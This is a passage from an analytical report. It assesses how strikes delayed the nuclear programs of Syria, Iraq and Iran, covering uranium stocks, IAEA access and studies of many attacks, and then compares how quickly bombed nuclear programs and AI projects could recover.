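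Syria's loss of its supplier, North Korea, is a better explanation for those first years. Syria could make fuel rods, but it probably couldn't build a reactor alone. Its only declared reactor was a 30-kilowatt research model, less than a thousandth as powerful as Osirak. In October 2007, a month after the raid, North Korea promised the United States and four other countries that it wouldn't pass nuclear technology to anyone. It might have broken the promise, but it and Syria now knew that Israel and the United States had discovered their last project. Iraq also lost its reactor supplier, but it had enough trained people and oil money to switch to a method that needed less outside help. Syria's economy produced about $40 billion in 2007, so a program on the scale that Reiter describes for Iraq would have cost a quarter of one year's output.

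Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 brief generalizes this explanation. A country with little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may find no one willing to sell it the technology. A country that can already make its own bomb material needs less time to rebuild and has more people with a stake in doing so. Braut-Hegghammer expects the results of an attack to be least predictable for countries between these two.

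Exposure also made a second attempt more dangerous, because secrecy had been Al Kibar's best protection. After 2007 Syria had to assume that foreign agencies were studying every large new building in the country, and that Israel would bomb another reactor if it found one. Israel also kept watching what remained of the project. Shortly after Assad fell, it bombed the entrances to a site where his government had stored material from the project, and Israeli officials told Axios that Israel later threatened to bomb the site again if the material stayed there.

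These explanations overlap too much to separate using one case. Exposure frightened Syria and probably its supplier, and the shortage of specialists mattered more once foreign help was gone. No one knows whether Assad ever asked his officials to try again. Syria's case shows that a single raid on one building can be followed by no recovery at all, even when the fuel survives, but the result might have been different if Syria had been able to build its own reactors or had stayed at peace for another ten years.

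## How far back did the 2025 and 2026 strikes set Iran's nuclear program?

Unlike Syria, Iran didn't need a foreign supplier to start again. It made its own centrifuges and had run its own enrichment plants for years when Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterward they estimated nine months to a year, and they hadn't changed that estimate two months into a second war in 2026. Restoring the plants would probably take years, but as far as anyone knows, Iran still has most of the uranium it had already enriched.

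### What Iran had in June 2025

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Three were working enrichment plants, two at Natanz in central Iran and one at Fordow, deep inside a mountain. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, Iran told the agency about a fourth plant, at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's enrichment sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

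Iran also had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). More than nine-tenths of it was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas. The table divides that part by enrichment level. The last column shows how much unwanted uranium-238 is mixed with each kilogram of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs.

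| Enriched up to | Amount in June 2025 | Uranium-238 per kilogram of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural uranium) | Not included | About 140 kg |
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 49 kg |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 19 kg |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 4 kg |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 0.7 kg |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | None declared | 0.1 kg |

Going from 60% enrichment to weapons grade is a short step, because the centrifuges have already removed nearly all the uranium-238 they need to. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the material further.

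### What the strikes destroyed

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA believes the attacks hit seven facilities that held nuclear material. These were the three working enrichment plants and four facilities at Isfahan that converted uranium from one chemical form to another or made reactor fuel. The attacks also damaged an unfinished reactor at Khondab.

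The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* concludes that the attacks effectively destroyed the enrichment program, and that Iran won't come near its earlier capability for a long time. The group later judged that none of the installed centrifuges still worked. Iran had also lost much of its ability to make new centrifuges and the uranium gas to feed them. But the attacks left stocks of enriched uranium, and probably some centrifuges that Iran had built but not installed.

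Iran's enriched uranium was harder to destroy than the plants. Iran kept much of its most highly enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, and the tunnels seem to have survived. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe much of the uranium enriched to 60% is intact.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting the war in which Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American strikes concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel also hit nuclear targets. The IAEA saw in satellite images that the entrance buildings of the larger Natanz plant were damaged and that a heavy water production plant at Khondab was severely damaged. A structure about 350 meters from the reactor at the Bushehr nuclear power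 plant was also damaged.

These attacks added little to the damage at the enrichment plants. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Institute for Science and International Security found that they focused instead on weaponization, the work of turning enriched uranium into a usable bomb. One target, Min Zadai, may have been important to Iran's effort to recover its weapons skills after June 2025. The institute concluded that weapons work had suffered a major setback, partly because the strikes killed key people (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*).

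The two sides agreed to a truce on 7 April. But by July the United States was striking Iran again, and American intelligence analysts saw the two countries as stuck between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

### Estimates from a few months to many years

Hours after the American bombing, President Trump said that Iran's enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Within three days, news organizations reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had preliminarily assessed that the program was set back only a few months. An American official told NPR (2025) that critical infrastructure at Fordow had suffered "limited" damage.

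Other officials and analysts soon published their own estimates. The table lists these alongside later ones. The figures come from public statements from the summer of 2025, the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, and Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026).

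| Who | When | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (preliminary) | June 2025 | A few months | Setback to the program |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Many years | Setback to Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | June 2025 | Years | Time to rebuild several key facilities |
| IAEA head Rafael Grossi | June 2025 | Months, or less | Time to get some centrifuges enriching again |
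| Pentagon | July 2025 | One to two years | Setback to the program |
| US intelligence agencies | Summer 2025 | Nine months to a year | Time to build one bomb |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, independent analysts | After the June 2025 strikes | A year | Time to build one bomb |
| US intelligence agencies | May 2026 | Nine months to a year | Time to build one bomb |
| Ephraim Asculai, Israeli analyst | November 2026 | Perhaps no more than two or three further years | Delay from the military damage |

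The American estimate of nine months to a year is the time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, not the length of the delay. Before the strikes, the same agencies had put that time at three to six months. If both ends of the range moved together, the strikes added about six months. The increase could be as small as three months (from six to nine) or as large as nine (from three to twelve).

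The agencies' estimate of nine months to a year also counts from when Iran decides to build a bomb. If Iran had started in July 2025 and worked at the pace they expected, it would have had a bomb between April and July 2026. In May 2026 the agencies' estimate was still the same, which makes sense only if they thought Iran hadn't started. If Iran had decided to build a bomb that month, by that estimate it would have had one between February and May 2027.

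The 2026 strikes left the figure unchanged partly because most of them weren't aimed at nuclear sites. In a Reuters story, Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of the program, said that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach. Some analysts added that few large nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy. American officials had considered sending troops into the Isfahan tunnels to take the uranium.

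### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding whole facilities and Grossi about restarting a few groups of centrifuges, so they could both be right. If Iran could make and install 500 centrifuges a month (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would have 1,000 running after two months but would need 44 months to replace all 22,000.

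Iran could make one bomb with far fewer than 22,000 centrifuges. It built up that number over many years and used most of them to enrich large amounts of natural uranium to low levels. A much smaller plant could enrich Iran's existing 60% uranium to weapons grade. Destroying the big plants therefore greatly reduced how much new enriched uranium Iran could make each year, but did much less to delay a first bomb made from uranium it already had.

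Estimates of how long Iran would need to build one bomb depend on assumptions about what survived. According to CSIS, Acton and Lewis get their figure of a year by assuming that Iran restarts its surviving centrifuges, builds more, opens another, undeclared plant and uses its already enriched uranium. CSIS says that a lot would have to go right for Iran but that nobody can rule this out. If the uranium were out of reach under rubble, or the spare centrifuges didn't exist, Iran would need much longer.

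The Israeli estimate of many years may also include the loss of people and weapons laboratories, which matter less to how soon Iran could have enough bomb-grade uranium. CSIS thinks Israel's view deserves weight because Israeli spies have thoroughly penetrated Iran's military and political institutions. But Israel and the Trump administration had carried out the attacks and wanted them to look successful. The Defense Intelligence Agency had less reason to want a favorable answer, but it produced its estimate within days and had low confidence in it.

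Asculai worked for more than 40 years at the Israel Atomic Energy Commission and is now at the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli research center. He told Cohen that the attacks had delayed the program substantially, but that he wasn't sure the damage would hold it back for more than another two or three years. His is perhaps the most useful of the long estimates, because he made it after both rounds of strikes and had seen how little Iran had rebuilt.

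### What inspectors can no longer see

After each IAEA report, the Institute for Science and International Security used to estimate how quickly Iran could make weapons-grade uranium. It stopped after the June 2025 war, for the first time in more than 15 years. According to a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, to make a new estimate the group would have had to guess how many centrifuges had survived outside the bombed plants, whether they worked, and how much enriched uranium Iran could access.

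Before the strikes, the IAEA knew much more about Iran's uranium than about its centrifuges. It aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, and it had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. It estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. Inspectors could also see the centrifuges installed in declared plants, but since February 2021 Iran had kept them out of the workshops that made centrifuge parts and assembled and tested the machines. Nobody outside Iran therefore knew how many spare centrifuges the country had when the bombing began.

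The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety in June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran canceled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Iran did let inspectors return to undamaged facilities. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once (the other was a power plant in early construction) but none of the bombed ones.

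The second war stopped even these visits. Since then inspectors have returned only to Bushehr, in June and September 2026. The European Union complained to the IAEA's board that the agency couldn't carry out any inspections in the reporting period between the two visits. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes their statement that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning to the damaged sites.

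Estimates of the uranium's current location rely on what inspectors knew in June 2025 and on satellite images taken since. The IAEA believes about half of the 60% uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms are at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). That leaves at least 74 kilograms elsewhere, enough for nearly two bombs by the IAEA's measure. Grossi said in November that the agency doesn't know where Iran's nuclear material is, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

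The strikes therefore lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb but made it less likely that anyone would notice if Iran started. Before June 2025, inspectors would probably have discovered within weeks that a large amount of uranium enriched to 60% was missing. Iran could now move the same amount without inspectors finding out, although satellites or spies might detect it. A country that wants to stop Iran from building a bomb could be better off if Iran needed six months and was inspected regularly than if it needed a year and was not inspected.

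### Tunnels and hidden sites

The biggest known gap in the evidence is the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on the eve of the war. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnel network. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but gave no details of the damage. The plant could be an empty hall or have centrifuges ready to run.

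Asculai calls Isfahan the most dangerous nuclear site in Iran because so much of what a program needs may be there. It had facilities to prepare uranium for enrichment and to process it afterward, as well as the tunnels for storage and possibly the new plant. How much of this still works is unknown. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance and asked to inspect the uranium inside, but Iran refused.

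Iran has also been digging into a mountain south of Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain or Kolang-Gaz La. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes progress visible in satellite images from September 2025. The institute didn't think the site was operating that June, which may be why no aircraft attacked it. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) says that another report raised alarm about the mountain a year later, and that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike it.

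The same mountains contain an older set of tunnels from 2007. Iran has strengthened their entrances, which could protect them from bombs or make it harder for inspectors to get in. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* raises the possibility that Iran moved enriched uranium into these tunnels from the main Natanz site during the war.

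Satellite images can show Iran digging, burying an entrance or driving trucks into a tunnel, but not whether the trucks carry uranium, centrifuges or concrete. There is no public proof that Iran has enriched uranium since June 2025, but the IAEA can't confirm that enrichment has stopped.

### Has Iran started to rebuild?

On 27 October 2026, 16 months after the first strikes, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had found no activity to repair or rebuild any of the facilities damaged in either year, according to WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Iraq had set up its secret enrichment office within about eight months of the raid on Osirak, but satellite images couldn't have shown it.

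Iran has done some work at the bombed sites. At Isfahan it sorted and salvaged rubble for months, and by late January 2026 it had put a new roof on the steel frame of a destroyed building. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) says the building's purpose is unknown, but that signs suggest a connection with making centrifuges. The IAEA also saw unexplained activity at Natanz and Fordow before the second war.

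These observations may be consistent with Grossi's statement. A roof can protect salvaged equipment or hide it from satellites without bringing a plant back into use, and a centrifuge workshop may not be on the agency's list of nuclear facilities. His statement is good evidence that Iran isn't openly restoring the large enrichment plants. It is little evidence against a small workshop elsewhere, because the agency has no inspectors who could look for one.

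### The killing of scientists

Israel killed some of Iran's leading nuclear scientists in June 2025. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said that month that at least 14 had been killed and that their loss would set the program back by years. The 2026 strikes killed others involved in weapons work, but no reliable public count covers both wars.

Analysts disagree about how much the killings matter. According to the Miami Herald, Albright told Reuters that bombs can't destroy knowledge but can destroy know-how, and that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as designed. Asculai says Iran still has all the people and knowledge it needs. They may be thinking of different kinds of work. Iran ran large enrichment plants for years, so many engineers and technicians know how to operate centrifuges. Far fewer people have worked on a warhead, so a dozen or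 so deaths could remove much of the country's experience with warheads.

That experience was already old. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe Iran stopped its organized warhead program in 2003, although Israel and some experts think it secretly preserved important parts. Someone who was 35 when the program stopped was 57 when the bombing began. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that bomb designers learn by working beside experienced ones, Iran had limited time to pass on what these people knew, and the killings shortened it.

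Younger scientists could still work from documents and relearn the rest, as designers in other countries have done, but they might take longer or build a device that fails. The American estimate of nine months to a year may not fully account for this, so the delay to a working bomb could be longer. The killings probably delayed enrichment less, because Iran has many more people trained in it.

### Unable to rebuild, or waiting?

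Iran has not rebuilt its plants, perhaps because it can't or perhaps because it has chosen not to while its enemies are ready to bomb them again. There is evidence for both. Iran lost most of its ability to make centrifuges and uranium gas, and without those a repaired hall would be useless. But it can still do heavy construction, because it has kept digging at Pickaxe Mountain and has buried and reinforced tunnel entrances. Asculai thinks Iran also has most or all of the equipment it needs.

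The threat of another attack is reason enough for Iran to wait. A new enrichment plant at Natanz would be visible from space long before it produced anything. Iran's air defenses are also weaker, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued makes it harder for Iran to protect its sites if it ever rushes toward a bomb. The United States is offering up to $20 million for information about the program, which makes secrecy harder too.

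Iran is keeping inspectors out. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran said that talks on inspections couldn't resume while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. Iran also worried that information given to the IAEA might leak or be misused. It may sincerely fear that telling inspectors what survived would help an attacker choose targets, but keeping them out would also help it hide a weapons program.

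The eight months between the two wars are the best evidence of what Iran does when nobody is bombing it. Iran cleared rubble, covered one building, strengthened tunnels and, if the suspicions about Min Zadai are correct, tried to recover its weapons skills, but it didn't restore the big plants. It seems more likely that Iran was protecting what it had left than that it had given up on the program. Eight months was too short to tell whether Iran would have begun a new plant once it had the parts.

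Suppose Iran needs two years to restore enrichment on a useful scale but waits five years before starting because it expects another attack. Iran would have its new plant after seven years, but the damage would account for only two of them. The other five would depend on the United States and Israel remaining able and willing to strike. Iran could also make centrifuges in secret while it waited, and would then need less than two years to rebuild.

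Keeping up the threat has been expensive. During the 2026 war Iran severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The American analysts cited by Asharq Al-Awsat in July didn't expect the continuing strikes to soften Iran's position in negotiations.

The attacks may also have given Iran more reason to want a bomb. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reports that by June 2026 Western officials saw a greater risk of Iran secretly pursuing a weapon than before the first strikes. Albright rejects the idea that Iran came out of the war stronger, according to Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026). Both views can be right, because a country can be less able to build a bomb but more determined to have one, as Iraq was after 1981.

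Iran says it will rebuild, and in December 2026 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country's own technical expertise would make this possible, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). An Iranian official speaking through state media would probably say this whether or not it was true. But his claim about expertise is close to the view of Asculai, who has no reason to flatter Iran. Most likely, Iran can't quickly restore the enrichment industry it had in June 2025, but could have begun a smaller version by now and has either decided to wait or hidden the work well.

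## What carries over from nuclear programs to AI projects?

Iraq, Syria and Iran responded so differently to being bombed that an average of the three would not be very useful. Studies of more attacks find modest delays at best, and most of the programs they cover were small and depended on a few hard-to-replace parts. An isolated AI project closely resembles those programs, a supply-limited project partly resembles them, and a large project hardly resembles them at all.

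### Studies of many attacks

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They judged each attack by whether it delayed the target country's ability to build a bomb, so a raid that destroyed a building could still count as a failure. They found that peacetime attacks caused short delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were.

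The wartime attacks include an Allied campaign against a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. Fuhrmann reports that British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, and that hundreds of bombs dropped in November 1943 set back production by only a few months. Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry, so they are weak evidence of how well a deliberate attack on a weapons program works.

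The peacetime finding rests on even less evidence. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2012 summary of their research, counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Braut-Hegghammer weakened the Iraqi half of that evidence in 2011 by showing that the raid on Osirak also set off a secret weapons program. Braut-Hegghammer's brief for the Belfer Center says that arguably only three attacks in history have singled out nuclear sites, those on Norway, Iraq and Syria. A conclusion drawn from 16 attacks therefore depends heavily on how one interprets two or three of them.

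Fuhrmann and Kreps also predicted that bombing Iran would work less well than bombing Iraq or Syria had. Iran had spread its program over many sites, might have hidden others, relied less on foreign suppliers, and had enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly. In June 2025, the attackers overcame the problem of many sites by hitting all three working enrichment plants. The worry about hidden sites was justified, since inspectors still haven't seen the plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. But Iran hasn't openly rebuilt, and the Arms Control Association found no evidence that it had resumed enrichment. Rebuilding depended on a decision by Iran's leaders as well as on skilled people.

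Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb. That makes sense, because a young program may have most of its equipment in one building and no stock of bomb material to fall back on. The 2026 strike model, *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, also favors attacking AI projects early, partly because the attacker then has fewer sites to hit.

### The attacks that never happened

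Governments choose which programs to attack, so the programs they have bombed aren't a fair sample. Fuhrmann lists several others that governments seriously considered attacking. President Kennedy looked at ways to destroy China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s, and Egypt had plans to hit Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant in the 1970s. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. The United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994.

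None of these attacks took place, and all five countries went on to have nuclear weapons. Attackers did bomb the programs of Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran, and as far as anyone knows, none of those four has built a bomb. Bombing may not explain this difference, because the two groups were different from the start. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility and neither was close to a weapon, which made them easier to attack. The United States left China and North Korea alone partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. Germany, Iraq and Syria also went through wars that might have ended their programs even without the bombing.

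Another selection bias could make bombing look less effective than it is. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which covers 1941 to 2000, found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation did not seem to deter them. If governments tend to bomb their most aggressive rivals, they may be bombing the ones most determined to rebuild. The first bias probably matters more for a large AI project, though, because attackers have had their clearest successes against programs with one main site, and a large AI project has dozens.

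Researchers who study nuclear threats have the same difficulty. Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that the debate over whether such threats work is misleading because it doesn't properly account for how states choose when to make them.

Nobody can observe the program that would have existed without an attack. Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, assumed a rate of plutonium production that would have yielded enough for one bomb in about four months. The Congressional Research Service, which Reiter cites, thought 10 to 30 years was more likely. If it would have taken close to 30 years, the raid hardly delayed an Iraqi bomb.

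The delay to an AI project might be easier to estimate than the delay to a nuclear program. Analysts could compare the project with rivals that were level with it before the attack, and they would know roughly how many chips it had on order. But the comparison would be unreliable if the rivals changed their plans after the attack, for example by moving their chips to safer places.

### Comparing the parts

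*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to uranium enrichment because each relies on one input that is hard to produce, chips for AI and uranium for nuclear energy. Comparing chips to centrifuges is more useful for understanding recovery from an attack, since chips train models much as centrifuges enrich uranium. A trained model is then like enriched uranium, because both store the results of work already done.

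| Part | Nuclear program | AI project | Which can recover it more easily? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored work | Enriched uranium, which takes months or years to make | Weights, which take minutes or hours to copy | AI project |
| Machines | Centrifuges, built for one purpose and rarely for sale | Chips, mass-produced for many customers | AI project, if anyone will sell to it |
| Buildings | Can fit in tunnels or ordinary factories | Large, hot halls that need a lot of power | Nuclear program |
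| Skilled people | Few know how to design a warhead | Thousands or tens of thousands can do frontier research | AI project |
| Suppliers | A few, usually under government control | A few companies, mostly in the United States and its allies | Depends on the project's allies |
| Money | A state budget | Customers, investors and perhaps a state | Usually the AI project |

Iran can divide its uranium among several hiding places but can't copy it. If it put equal amounts in three tunnels and lost two of them, it would lose two-thirds of the uranium. An AI project that kept a copy of its weights in each of three cities could lose two of the copies and still have the whole model.

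Hardly anyone outside an enrichment program needs uranium centrifuges, so Iran couldn't replace 22,000 of them by outbidding other customers. AI chips, however, have a huge civilian market, and a government can take chips from it in an emergency. Iraq made a similar plan in 1990 to use the fuel from its research reactors, but that would have been enough for only one crude bomb. The United States could give its leading AI project several times as many chips as the project had before the attack.

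Nuclear programs and AI projects both depend on a few suppliers, and a country that loses access to them can't easily find others. This is the closest similarity between the two, but the dependence hurts a project only if its suppliers refuse to sell to it.

Skilled people are scarce in both nuclear programs and AI projects, and secrecy makes the shortage worse. CSIS notes that killing Iranian scientists may discourage others from working openly, and that Iran will find it harder to recruit for a secret program because Israeli spies have penetrated its institutions so deeply. A secret AI project in an isolated state would have to recruit more like Iran, because it couldn't advertise for new engineers as an AI company can.

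### A fixed goal and a moving one

A first bomb needs a fixed amount of material. Suppose a country needs two more years to enrich enough uranium, and an attack stops its plant for one year without destroying the uranium it already has. If the plant then works as fast as before, the bomb is a year late.

An AI project could lose much less time. Suppose it also needs two more years, counting the better methods it expects to use along the way, and an attack leaves it without chips for the first year. Other laboratories keep improving their methods, so the compute needed for a given result falls to a third during that year. When the project gets its old number of chips back, it can do three times as much useful work with them as on the day of the attack. It reaches its goal about two months late.

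This assumes that the project can learn the new methods from others. If nobody had found any while it was idle, it would be a full year late, like the nuclear program. If a treaty restricted AI research everywhere, a strike on a project that violated it would therefore cause a longer delay, because the project couldn't catch up by copying its rivals.

The two-month delay might still do the project serious harm. A rival that had been level with it before the attack and kept working would now finish first. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States and still ended the American monopoly. But if the first superintelligence gives its owner lasting control over everyone else, as supporters of MAIM fear, finishing two months late could be as bad as never finishing.

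Outsiders would also find it harder to tell when an AI project had reached its goal than when a nuclear program had. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of a Soviet nuclear test on paper filters. It doubts that anything similar will reveal the first superintelligence. An attacker might therefore never learn how long its strike had delayed the project.

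### A secret program and an industry

Iraq spent more than $1 billion on enrichment in the 1980s. Allowing for inflation, the AI industry now spends about that much on chips and data centers every day. A large AI company can pay to replace a lost site from a much larger budget than any bombed nuclear program had.

The company also loses money while it waits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, a 1.2-gigawatt site would lose more than $6 billion. Iraq's weapons program had no customers, so it had no commercial reason to hurry after its reactor was destroyed.

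Investors can pull out of a country after an attack, which governments usually can't do. Some developers paused projects in the Gulf after Iran's drone attacks, while Saddam Hussein responded to the loss of the Osirak reactor by spending far more on his nuclear program. A company is likely to rebuild faster than a state if rebuilding looks profitable, but may not rebuild at all otherwise. Even then, its government could pay to rebuild if it thought the project was important enough.

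AI is also less secret than early nuclear programs were. The Modern War Institute contrasts the isolation of the Manhattan Project's scientists with the open models that have driven much recent AI progress. A bombed AI project can download some of what it needs, which most secret weapons programs couldn't have done.

### Does an isolated project resemble Syria?

Syria's nuclear program is a good match for an isolated AI project with only one site. Syria had one reactor, probably needed North Korea's help to build it, and had too few specialists to switch to another method. It also kept about one full load of fuel after the raid. An AI project that lost its site could likewise keep its weights but have too few chips to use them fully.

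However, a surviving AI model is more useful than surviving reactor fuel. Syria could not use its fuel without another reactor, but a single server can run a large AI model and is far easier to smuggle and hide than a reactor. The AI project would probably recover some of its abilities, though perhaps not enough to train a better model.

Isolation alone doesn't stop a program. North Korea built its own reactor at Yongbyon from a declassified British design, and nobody bombed the reactor. But an isolated state would find advanced AI chips much harder to make than a reactor of that kind. Even China, with its huge electronics industry, can't yet match the best foreign chips. If a treaty also brought inspections and a ban on sales, the project's position would be closer to Iraq's after 1991 than to Syria's in 2007, and the project would be even less likely to recover than Iraq's program was.

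### Does a supply-limited project resemble Iraq?

Iraq from 1981 to 1991 is a useful comparison. It lost its foreign supplier but kept its scientists and money, and switched to a method that needed less outside help. A Chinese project that lost foreign chips could similarly rely more on Huawei's chips, use methods that need less compute, and train across several smaller sites. Some of this, like Iraq's enrichment work, would be harder for outsiders to see than one large building.

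China's starting position is much stronger than Iraq's was. Iraq had to learn how to enrich uranium, while China already makes its own AI chips and trains models close to the best in the world. In this respect China is more like Iran, which could make its own centrifuges before the attacks. The Belfer Center brief suggests that bombing a country with such advanced technology may speed up its program if its leaders had not yet agreed to build a weapon. An attack might end China's current policy, which *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes as favoring robots and the use of AI in industry over a race to superintelligence.

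More determination would help China less than it helped Iraq, though. Iraq could expand its nuclear staff many times over after the raid because the program was so small. China's government is already trying hard to make more chips, but it is short of memory and advanced manufacturing equipment. An attack might persuade the government to give one laboratory most of the country's chips, but China couldn't quickly make many more.

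### Has anyone bombed a program like the largest AI projects?

No nuclear program of comparable strength has ever been attacked. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither attack happened. Iran had several sites in 2025, but no allies to send it new centrifuges and no civilian industry with spare ones.

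Germany's ball-bearing industry in the Second World War is a closer match for an AI project than any of the bombed nuclear programs. In August 1943 American bombers hit factories in Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's bearings, and output there fell by about two-thirds. Germany used its stocks, imported more from Sweden, moved production to other towns and redesigned machines to need fewer bearings. An American survey after the war found no evidence that the attacks on the industry had measurably reduced essential war production. A large AI project could recover in similar ways, by using surviving chips, buying new ones, moving work to other sites and finding methods that need less compute.

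The comparison isn't perfect, because bearings were cheap and simple compared with AI chips, and most of the chips come from factories in one place. If those factories were lost, there might be no outside supplier like Sweden, which sold bearings to Germany.

### What still applies to AI

In both fields, the delay depends on which lost part takes longest to replace. For Germany's reactor program, that part was heavy water, because the Norwegian plant was its only source. In 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry Germany was using to ship the remaining heavy water home. In Iran, by contrast, the highly enriched uranium seems to have survived. Dumbacher's *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* concludes from the 2026 war that air attacks can delay a program like Iran's but can't eliminate it without ground troops. For a large AI project, the slowest part to replace is likely to be electric power. In the Carnegie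 Endowment's model, power is also the biggest influence on what a new data center earns. For a supply-limited or isolated project, the slowest part to replace is the chips.

Outside supply matters just as much. The United States stopped two nuclear efforts in the 1970s without bombing, according to RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025). It used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on American protection to press South Korea not to buy a French reprocessing plant and Taiwan to shut down a reactor. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that a strike can have a similar effect by making suppliers less willing to deal with the target, as France was after the raid on Osirak. A strike probably wouldn't deter the suppliers of a large American AI project, because they are in friendly countries. It would also have little effect on supply to an isolated project that suppliers were already barred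 from dealing with.

The will to rebuild matters for AI projects too, but waiting sets them back more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued after the June 2025 strikes that their effect would depend on Iran's political choices and on diplomacy, since bombs can't destroy knowledge or motives. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, in an analysis reported by Iran International, expects that Iran may delay rebuilding for as long as it thinks doing so would provoke another attack. Iran can wait because enriched uranium will still be usable in ten years. AI chips, however, are typically useful for only a few years, and a saved model falls further behind the best ones every month. An AI project that waited five years for the danger to pass would still have its files, but most of its surviving chips would be obsolete and its rivals would be five years ahead.

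## What would keep a bombed project from rebuilding?

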